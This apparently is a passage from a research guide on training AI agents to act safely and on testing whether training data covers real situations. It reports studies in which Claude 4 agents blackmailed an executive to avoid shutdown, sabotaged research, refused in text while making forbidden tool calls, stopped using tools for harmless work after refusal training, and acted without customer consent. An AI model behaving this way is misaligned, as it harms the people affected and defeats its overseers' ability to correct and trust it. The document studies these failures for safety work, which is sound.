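Safety reminders helped every model, but a gap remained in all of them. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Wording may explain part of the gap, since the requests in the tool version named specific tools to use.

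A model can also refuse a request and act on it at the same time. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes wrote a refusal while making the forbidden tool call. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool that fetched web pages. Of the calls the models made for harmful requests, 33.6% came with a written refusal. Someone who read only the messages would count those attempts as safe.

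Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text sometimes also reduces its harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved a tool. In three models, the share of new harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for about 95% or more of harmless requests. Of the other four models, one also made fewer harmless calls, two stopped making harmless calls, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Each result comes from a single training run, but together they suggest that a developer can't assume that chat training has changed an agent's actions or that it has left ordinary tool use intact.

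Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give reasons to expect poor transfer, citing differences in what the model receives, what it can do, how long the interaction lasts and how the harness guides its reasoning. In a chat about consent, the model reads a short description that makes the ethical issue obvious, then answers once. The shop's agent has to notice the customer's "no" among many messages and tool results, and keep acting on it over several steps. Other companies can also put a model into harnesses its developer never used, so practice in one harness may not be enough for good conduct, just as it may not be enough for ability.

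Gupta and colleagues found a partial explanation. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented only some of these calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool, so developers can't fix the problem just by strengthening this activity.

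Chat training can even hide existing misconduct. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the intended task) included a misaligned model, one that behaved in ways its developers did not want. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, standard chat-style training made this model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

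Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated a similar failure in Anthropic's released models. In one fictional test, an agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Agents built on Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the post, reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time. Other tests gave the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

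The researchers considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. Claude had generalised badly from other training, such as training to improve its abilities.
3. The safety training had gaps, so Claude hadn't learned how to act in these situations and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment data, the data meant to teach it good conduct, was chats without tool use. This had been enough when people used models mainly for chat. They suggest that in the blackmail test, Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI character might in the science fiction in its training data.

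Several results support this. In a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety training had tied good conduct to the Claude character, although the rate was still quite high under its own name. Training a model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI before ordinary chat training significantly reduced misconduct, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its alignment training on a smaller model, misconduct fell only slightly and levelled off early, which suggests that more of the same data wouldn't have solved the problem.

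The evidence for a gap is good, but the case against the second explanation is weaker. Stories about well-behaved AI might reduce misconduct whatever its cause. The researchers also note that alignment kept improving during RL, but those runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so they couldn't show how training for ability affects alignment. Better coverage of safe conduct also wouldn't repair environments in which a model can cheat, or has to cheat to succeed, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later reported that such environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

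### Testing the role of pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that pretraining affects conduct. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of the models, they added invented articles, stories and other documents about AI, amounting to about 1% of the training text. Each test question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. There were two sets of questions, and the researchers had written documents to match the situations in only one of them.

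| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to questions without matching documents. After identical further training, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. Each test was a single question with two written options, so the results support the idea that models fall back on their pretraining, but they don't show that an agent would act the same way.

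The safety examples in the later training dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking. The model pretrained on good examples became slightly worse during this stage, which Tice and colleagues attribute to that mismatch.

### Near-copies of the test and advice to users

Kutasov and colleagues tried to fill Claude's gap by training on situations like the test. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an agent had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent declined the unethical option. The average rate of misconduct in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

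Next, they kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses. They generated these with added system prompt instructions, such as to operate transparently, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training. In the new responses, the agent still declined the unethical option but tended to explain why it was wrong instead of ignoring it. Training on the best version reduced misconduct to about 3%.

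In a third dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma. In one example, the head of cybersecurity for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and possible safeguards but leaves the decision to the people responsible. In the shop, a manager might ask whether to mark late parcels as delivered to meet the team's target. The agent only gives advice, and has no tool to use or goal of its own to protect.

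| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, keeping only good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

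The post's introduction gives the rate after training on advice as zero, but its later comparison with the 19% result implies about 1%. Either way, training on advice matched training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, using about one twenty-eighth of the data.

The final rewrite was the most important step in making the advice. In this step, Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote its answer to follow that part more closely. Rewriting the users' questions made little difference, since misconduct was only 2% without it.

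These comparisons seriously challenge the idea that a developer only has to include the right situations. The near-copies most resembled the test situations, yet they helped least when the responses were poor. With similar situations and better responses, misconduct fell from 15% to 3% in one comparison and from 19% to 1% in the other. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain this, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

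Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, which is plausible but goes a little beyond what the experiment shows. The rewritten answers could also have been clearer or more consistent, or may have left out questionable advice that the earlier filters missed. To isolate the effect of reasons, a developer could take the best answers, delete only the explanations, and train a second copy of the model on what remains. These explanations are the ones the user sees, because the researchers turned off Claude's private reasoning for these datasets.

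### How training near the test can hide a wider fault

Training on near-copies of test situations also makes the test less informative, because it can lower the test result while leaving most of the misconduct in place. Suppose an agent misbehaves 22% of the time in each of 100 equally common kinds of situation, and the test includes three of them. If this training reduces misconduct to 1% in those three and changes nothing else, the test result falls from 22% to 1%, but the overall rate falls only to 21.4%.

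Something similar seems to have happened with Claude. Training on the near-copies lowered the rate in the three tests but didn't improve results on Anthropic's held-out assessment, in which an automated auditor looks for many kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios before release, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the held-out assessment.

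Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness against one particular trick for getting around safety rules. The shop's developer therefore has to judge how narrow a fault is. If the agent skips confirmation only because one tool's description wrongly makes the step optional, the developer can correct the description and train on that tool. If the agent tends to override customers whenever that completes the task, training on examples with that one tool could fix the tested case but leave the habit in place.

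Published tests lose value for the same reason. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario with four newer models. It found that the models now refuse the published versions and concluded that a real test needs harder, less public scenarios. Anthropic also reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in its version of the test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found other kinds of misconduct in leading agents.

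### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations that a model brings from pretraining. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on documents written to resemble ordinary web pages, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts discussing the constitution, and then on ordinary chats. More than 300 million tokens of the web-style documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large set that emphasised stories about well-behaved AI reduced it from 65% to 19%.

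In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories showed an AI handling difficult conversations calmly and described its thinking. The researchers don't know whether this focus on good mental habits was necessary, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

The 19% here can't be compared with the 1% from training on advice, because the experiments began with different models and used different tests. The amounts of data still matter to the shop's developer. Someone adapting an existing model could realistically write and check 3 million tokens of advice, while hundreds of millions of tokens of documents make more sense for a company that trains its own base models.

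### Adding tools the agent doesn't need

The closest thing to a direct test of coverage used Anthropic's RL environments for harmlessness. In the original versions, a user usually made a harmful request or tried to trick the model into breaking its rules, and there was little or no system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' messages but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances in which helping might seem acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always in the conversation, so the new versions were still quite unlike the blackmail test.

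Mixing these versions with the original chats made results on the misconduct tests improve faster during training. The post's introduction describes a substantial reduction in misconduct, but the section reporting the experiment calls the improvement "small but significant". The second description is safer to rely on because it accompanies the results. The experiment changed the tools and system prompts together, so it doesn't show that unused tools alone would help.

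The method is attractive because it takes little work. The shop's developer could take existing conversations in which the agent should refuse, attach the shop's 15 tools and vary the system prompt. The agent would practise declining requests that it had a tool to carry out, but not noticing a problem halfway through a real task, such as withdrawn consent that appears only after two successful tool calls.

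### Whether safe conduct survives further training

Developers often continue to train an agent for task success after its safety training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested the effect of this later training with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a medicine without stating the dose.

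All 19 open models in the study scored poorly for safety, because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out what the right action was. In the dosage example, one model guessed a new dose and entered it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't cover this case, because the request isn't harmful. After safety training on ToolEmu, the same model asked which dose the user wanted.

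Plaut used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of attempts and makes the better one more likely. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had one round of training for safety and then another for helpfulness. If $S_s$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $S_h$ the score after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{sh}$ the score after both in that order, the share of the safety gain that persists is

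$$\frac{S_{sh}-S_h}{S_s-S_h}.$$

The average was 84%. When Plaut reversed the order, later safety training removed nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. Both results could arise if the helpfulness training had little effect. Plaut doubts this but hasn't ruled it out.

Across all the versions of training, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, and differences in one accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. Training on both goals together didn't avoid this trade-off, although that dataset was smaller. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because an agent can usually score well on both by looking up the missing information before it acts, and GPT-5.1 did well on both. The smaller models didn't learn this approach, even though their training data included examples of it.

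Kutasov and colleagues also prepared several versions of a smaller Claude model, some of them trained on the constitution, and then gave them all further RL. The versions that behaved better before this RL still behaved better after it. However, the RL was itself aimed at harmlessness, so it was an easy test of whether good conduct lasts.

Neither study shows what happens when later training rewards the agent for cutting corners. In Bao and colleagues' experiment with lost replies, RL with a verifier that didn't check for consent made the agent far more likely to go ahead without it. That agent hadn't first been taught to wait for consent, whereas Plaut's models had first learned to be cautious, so the results don't conflict. They suggest that the shop's developer should keep consent checks in the reward throughout later training, instead of relying on the effects of earlier training to last.

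### Wider situations or better principles

*Teaching Claude Why* supports both widening the range of situations and teaching principles, and argues that combining them works best. The results for principles are more impressive. A small set of advice worked as well as a far larger set of test-like scenarios, while adding tools and varied prompts gave only a modest gain. But this evidence comes from one company's models and a few fictional dilemmas. Claude could already write good ethical explanations when prompted, and a small open model may learn much less from reading them. Nawal and colleagues' refusal training also had uneven results, which is a reason for caution.

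Principles should help most when the right action follows from them. An agent that has learned that customers decide what happens to their orders could apply this when a customer withdraws consent, changes her address or doesn't want a refund, even if its training data covered only one of these cases. But it couldn't infer from any principle that the shop allows only one change per order. It has to get that from the policy, and probably needs practice in applying it. Practice also matters when the hard part is noticing the problem. Most models could presumably explain why nobody should guess a patient's dose, but the agents in ToolEmu still acted before checking.

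*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes two other methods for training agents to act safely. AgentAlign combines refusals of harmful requests with multi-step examples of harmless work. The second method trains agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents on about 2,000 tasks in 349 environments, covering eight categories of risk and ten common kinds of failure. Including harmless work matters because an agent can look safe by doing nothing, as happened with the models that stopped using their tools after refusal training.

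For the shop, a reasonable dataset would combine a modest amount of carefully reviewed advice with trajectories in which the agent must go ahead, ask or refuse. Some trajectories should be nearly identical until the customer says yes, says no or doesn't answer, so that the agent can't do well by always choosing the same response. The developer should write the explanations as carefully as the actions, and leave a few kinds of misconduct out of the training data to test later whether the agent avoids those too.

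## Testing coverage before deployment

If training includes no examples of a kind of misconduct, an agent can't pass a test on it by repeating one. The shop's developer can judge the rest of the training set the same way, by holding out whole tools, environments, user types and failure types from training and testing the agent on them.

### Why a random split hides gaps

Test sets are often made by shuffling the examples and setting aside a tenth of them. Suppose the shop's 1,000 trajectories come from 50 templates, 20 from each. After the shuffle, every template will almost certainly still have trajectories in the training data, and a typical test example will have about 17 near-copies there. If no template includes a customer who withdraws her consent, the test set won't include one either, and the agent can score 95% without being tested on that case.

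Examples that share material should stay together when the data is split into training and test sets. When tasks share files, *Work Agents* (2026) recommends splitting by workspace or source. In the shop, all the tasks about one customer belong in the same set because they share her orders and address. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for separating environments as well as tasks.

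### Changing one thing at a time

Before training, the developer chooses a few whole groups to hold out of the training data. For the shop, these could be the gift-card tools, one simulated shop with its own returns policy, customers who withdraw consent, and stock lookups that return old figures. Each test includes one held-out element and keeps everything else familiar. The developer also runs a matching test without that element, such as the same exchange with a customer who doesn't withdraw her consent. If the agent usually passes the matching test but fails the one with the held-out element, that element is probably responsible.

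*AgentLTL* (2026) defines 17 patterns of tool calls, uses 15 for training and holds out two, which involve ending a loop and choosing between branches. The held-out patterns use only tools that also appear in training, so a failure on them can't be due to unfamiliar tools.

Tests that change several things at once may be closer to real use, but they don't identify the cause of a failure. In *DIVE*, Chen and colleagues list five ways a benchmark can differ from their training data: the tasks, the pool of tools, the tools offered for each task, the format of the calls, and whether actions change the environment. All nine of their unfamiliar benchmarks differ in at least two ways, and MedAgentBench, which uses a medical records system, differs in all five. Training raised the agent's score on MedAgentBench from 38.4% to 57.3%, which is good evidence of generalisation but doesn't show which difference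 causes the remaining failures.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) combines narrow and broad tests. The agent trains on nine kinds of workspace task, and the first test set contains new examples of those nine. The second adds six irrelevant tools and eight unfamiliar kinds of task. A developer could isolate the effect of the irrelevant tools by comparing results on the nine familiar kinds across the two sets. The third set takes place in an online shop, where none of the 17 tools shares a name, argument or type of record with the training tools. Four kinds of shop task require that nothing irreversible happens, so an agent that always acts will fail them.

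A tool held out of training may still work like one the agent has already used. *Toolcompass* (2026) tests agents on tools from held-out domains, but allows those tools to have functions similar to ones in training. A gift-card lookup works much like an order lookup, so success with it mainly shows that the agent can read an unfamiliar description. A tool that splits a payment between two cards would test a new function. The developer should report results for familiar and new functions separately.

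Held-out failures should also be realistic. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) rates each change to an environment from 1 to 5 on how plausible the condition is and how faithfully the software reproduces it. The ratings are rough because a language model gave each one only once, but the two criteria are useful. If an agent fails when every stock figure turns negative, the developer learns little about how it would perform in a real shop. Simulated customers differ from real ones, so some of the held-out users should be real people.

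Holding groups out removes training data the agent may need. To avoid this, the developer can train one agent without the held-out groups for testing and another on all the data for release. The test agent's results give some idea of how the released agent will handle situations nobody thought to include. If the developer adds data in response to a test, the group in that test is no longer held out. Training on data similar to a test can also improve the result on that test while leaving a broader weakness in place, so at least one group should stay unused until the end.

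### Covering 5,760 combinations

An agent may pass each of these tests and still fail when two new elements occur together. Suppose the developer's plan lists 12 task types, 10 tool families, 6 user states and 8 failure types (including "no failure"). That makes 5,760 combinations, each of which needs its own starting data and verifier.

Software testers handle the same problem with covering arrays. A pairwise covering array is a set of tests in which every pair of values from two different factors appears at least once. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give the example of an application that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. There are 72 possible configurations, but 10 tests are enough to cover every pair because each test covers 10 pairs.

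One test of the shop's agent might be an exchange that uses the payment tools, with an impatient customer and a call that times out. This covers six pairs, such as exchange with timeout and impatient customer with timeout. In total there are

$$120+72+96+60+80+48=476$$

pairs to cover. The first number is the 12 × 10 pairs of task type and tool family. No test can contain two of these, so the array needs at least 120 tests. With a careful arrangement of user states and failures, 120 are also enough. The developer has to leave out pairs that can't occur, such as a question about opening hours with the refund tools.

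The case for pairwise testing comes from studies of software faults. In a NASA database application, a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, and combinations of at most two values accounted for 93%. In other systems, finding every failure required combinations of four to six values. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more.

The shop has 2,736 combinations of three values. Each test covers four of them, so 120 tests can cover at most 480, or 18%. Covering them all would take at least 960 tests. The agent might handle a timeout during an exchange, a change of mind during an exchange, and a timeout after a change of mind in some other task, yet carry out the original exchange when all three occur together. An array also doesn't specify whether the customer changes her mind before or after the timeout, and the right response can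 depend on that order.

The guarantee depends on how the developer defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out in its tests of models that answer questions about images. If "impatient" and "changes her mind" are two of the six user states, no test will include an impatient customer who changes her mind. Making mood and changes of goal separate factors fixes this. It is also unknown whether agents' failures usually involve as few factors as those of ordinary software. A developer who suspects that a particular combination of three factors causes failures should add a test for it by hand.

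In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues measure which combinations existing tests cover when building a covering array isn't practical. The shop's developer could do the same with the training data, counting how many of the 476 pairs appear in the trajectories and how often.

### How much fifty successes prove

Suppose the agent passes all 50 tests with customers who withdraw their consent. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 50 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{50}$. The highest failure rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

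$$p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058.$$

At 95% confidence, the agent could therefore still fail with up to about 6% of these customers. If 1,000 customers a year withdraw consent, that would be up to 58 unwanted changes. When no trial fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Getting it below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. A single failure in 50 trials raises the limit to about 9%.

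The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and are a random sample of the situations of interest. Fifty runs of one conversation don't measure how the agent handles other conversations. A covering array isn't a random sample either, because it includes rare combinations far more often than they occur in use. Each of the six user states also appears in only about 20 of the 120 tests, and 20 successes with no failures still allow a failure rate as high as 14%. The developer needs the array to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate how often they will happen.

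Fewer trials are enough to detect a large gap. With 50 tasks in each group, a drop from 90% success on tasks with familiar users to 70% on matched tasks with a held-out user type is probably real, but a drop to 80% could easily be chance.

### Measuring variety

A developer who can't hold out every group may want to judge the training set directly. *What Makes Good Agentic Data?* proposes three criteria. Accuracy requires the environment, task, trajectory and verifier to be consistent with one another. Complexity is difficulty for a particular model in a particular set-up, so the same task can be useful for one agent and too easy for another. Diversity concerns how much the data cover and how much they repeat. Accuracy comes first, because it determines which examples are valid. If an example contains an order change that breaks the shop's policy, the developer should remove that example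 before counting how many kinds of order change the data contain.

| Measure of variety | What it can find in the shop's data | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Category counts | No trajectory has a customer who withdraws consent | Situations nobody listed; very uneven use |
| Text similarity | Hundreds of requests with nearly the same wording | Different wording for the same job |
| Tool-call patterns | Bottle and lamp exchanges that follow the same steps | Differences in what the user knows or wants |
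| Observed behaviour | The agent takes the same route in every attempt | Whether another route would be better |

Category counts depend on what the developer includes. The trajectories in *Davinci-Tool* (2026) make 4,672 differently named tools available to the model but include calls to only 2,260 of them. The training set-up also cuts off about 3% of the trajectories because they are too long, so a recovery near the end could be counted even though the model never trains on it. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes environments with duplicate structures before counting, and separately reports the number of distinct underlying websites, apps or code repositories.

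Tool use can also be very uneven. In the largest dataset in *TRACER* (2026), agents use 128 tools, but five of them account for half of the calls. Entropy takes this into account:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$. Raising 2 to the power of $H$ gives the number of equally used tools that would have the same entropy. For the 128 tools this is about 35. Another dataset in the same comparison uses only 81 tools but spreads its calls more evenly, for an equivalent of about 56.

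Developers sometimes combine several measures of coverage into one score. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the geometric mean of five kinds of coverage, so a zero in any of them makes the score zero. Reporting each figure separately is safer, because the combined score can look respectable even when one kind of coverage is low. If four are at 100% and the fifth is at 10%, the score is still 63%.

To measure how similar texts are, a model converts each one into a list of numbers and calculates the distance between lists. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) compares environments this way. But distance between texts is a poor guide to what the agent should do, because similar sentences such as "Yes, change it" and "No, don't change it" require opposite actions. The paper also counts how many task types and domains appear as the sample of tasks grows. If the count is still rising at the end, that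 suggests more tasks would bring new types.

How varied a dataset looks can depend heavily on the measure used. The varied *DIVE* trajectories had 20 times as many distinct sequences of calls as the web-search trajectories that Chen and colleagues compared them with, but only about twice as many distinct graphs of how the calls depended on one another. A language model inferred the graphs, so some may differ only because it labelled them inconsistently. The comparison can't show which measure explains the varied set's better results, because these measures and the number of tools all rose together.

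An agent's behaviour shows what it has learned to do with its training data. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a household task in which an agent must clean a ladle and put it on a table. After ordinary RL, the agent took the same six actions in all eight attempts. RL that rewarded variety produced several routes, with an average of 6.25 actions. More routes aren't always better. A shop may need only one reliable route for a bottle exchange, and *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) notes that varied tool use can mean either broad exploration or an inability to choose the right tool.

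None of these measures can replace held-out tests. *M³-Test* cites earlier work in which tests that activated more of a neural network's units didn't necessarily find more faults. The paper therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes. The shop's developer could likewise check whether a measure of variety predicts success on the held-out groups before using it to choose data.

### Testing under less convenient conditions

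Held-out tests can still be easier than real work if they give the agent clean data and exactly the right tools. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these conveniences. Its 437 tasks cover 27 domains and draw on requests from sites such as GitHub, Reddit and Kaggle. The agent gets general tools for browsing, searching, reading files and running code, and has access to the whole internet. Some tasks require it to find a specialised online tool. Others include messy data files or a request based on a faulty memory, such as a description of an anime with some details wrong.

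Each model had three attempts at every task, with up to 100 rounds of interaction. A language model compared the answers with the correct ones, and agreed with human checkers 98.9% of the time. The scores are averages over the three attempts:

| Model | Tool use | Data analysis | Search | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 39.2% | 45.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 37.2% |
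| Nex-N1-671B | 29.3% | 29.8% | 35.5% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.3% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3% | 12.3% | 22.6% | 20.7% |

These are 2025 models, and today's leading agents would probably do much better. The types of error are more useful to someone planning a dataset. Incorrect analysis accounted for 24.0% of failures on average and insufficient exploration for 22.8%, rising to 35.2% in search tasks. The most common error in tool use was relying on existing beliefs instead of checking them with a tool (24.7%), and in data analysis it was misunderstanding the instructions (27.0%). GPT-5 assigned these labels, so the exact shares are uncertain.

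Xi and colleagues also restored the conveniences one at a time. GPT-5 scored 61.7% when given important information directly and 49.6% when it had to find it in files. Supplying the right tools raised its score from 46.8% to 53.6%, and correcting the user's faulty memories raised it from 40.7% to 48.1%. The first two percentages can't both come from the same number of tasks, so part of that 12-point difference may be due to different tasks. Even with this help, GPT-5 failed at least 38% of the time, so the missing conveniences explain only some of its failures.

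For the shop, the equivalent would be to rerun each failed task with one difficulty removed. The developer could have the customer state her order number at the start, or replace the stale stock figures with correct ones. If the agent then succeeds, the difficulty matters, but the developer still has to find out whether more data would help the agent handle it.

### Is it a gap or a lack of ability?

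Grouping failures by task type can misidentify the gap in the training data. Yang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Don't Know*, note that an agent may fail at refunds and flight changes because of the arithmetic, or because the policy requires actions in a certain order. If the developer's data plan has no category for arithmetic, adding more refund examples may not help. Their system, EvoSyn, can therefore add new categories to the plan as well as examples to existing ones. A new category must be supported by observed failures, have a limited set of values, not overlap with existing categories, and be clearly useful for generating tasks. An 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 70.9% on two benchmarks after one round of data and 77.8% after the final round. Each round also added data, so the new categories may not explain the whole gain.

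Before adding training data, the developer should check that the task is possible and the verifier is correct. *Agent World Model in the Wild* tries each task with 24 combinations of model and harness, which is more informative than using one strong model. The developer should then check what the training set already contains. In *AutoSFT* (2026), an agent that plans training data ruled out adding examples for capabilities that already had ample data, on the grounds that more couldn't help. This rule is too strict, because the existing examples may be repetitive or contain poor responses, but it keeps the developer from assuming that every failure comes from a gap in the data.

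A small training run can then test the explanation. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses small-scale fine-tuning and separate evaluation to distinguish gaps in coverage from lasting limits on ability. The shop's developer could fine-tune one copy of the agent on a few hundred examples that fill the suspected gap and another on the same number of ordinary examples, then test both on new cases. If the first copy does clearly better, that is evidence of a coverage gap. If the targeted examples don't help and a stronger model succeeds without them, the agent more likely lacks the ability, although a larger dataset or a different training method might still work.

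| Test pattern | Likely gap | Experiment to confirm it | Sign that the model lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails when familiar tools have new names or formats | Too few forms of each tool | Train on the same tasks with varied tools, then test new forms | Still fails when the prompt matches each new tool to an old one |
| Handles renamed tools but not tools with new functions | Missing tool functions | Add tools with one new function, then test a held-out tool that shares it | Fails even with a worked example in the prompt |
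| Succeeds in training environments but fails in a held-out one | Too few environments | Replace some training tasks with tasks from new environments, then test another held-out one | Fails equally long and difficult tasks in familiar environments |
| Fails with one type of user | Missing user state | Add that user to existing tasks, then test new tasks | Fails the same tasks when the user is clear and cooperative |
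| Succeeds from a clean start but not after an error | Missing recoveries | Compare added recoveries with the same amount of ordinary successes | Can't repair the error when told where it is |
| Handles two complications separately but not together | Missing combination | Compare added combined examples with the same number of separate ones | Also fails tasks of the same length with only one complication |
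| Fails tasks on many subjects that all need arithmetic | Category missing from the plan | Add arithmetic tasks on some subjects, then test others | Gets the same sums wrong outside the agent task |
| Succeeds occasionally in many attempts but rarely in one | Situation present but too rare | Give the existing examples more weight | Success stays rare, while a stronger model succeeds reliably |
| Leaves the correct final record but skips the customer's consent | Verifier doesn't check consent | Add the check and retrain on the same tasks | Can't tell from the finished conversation whether she agreed |
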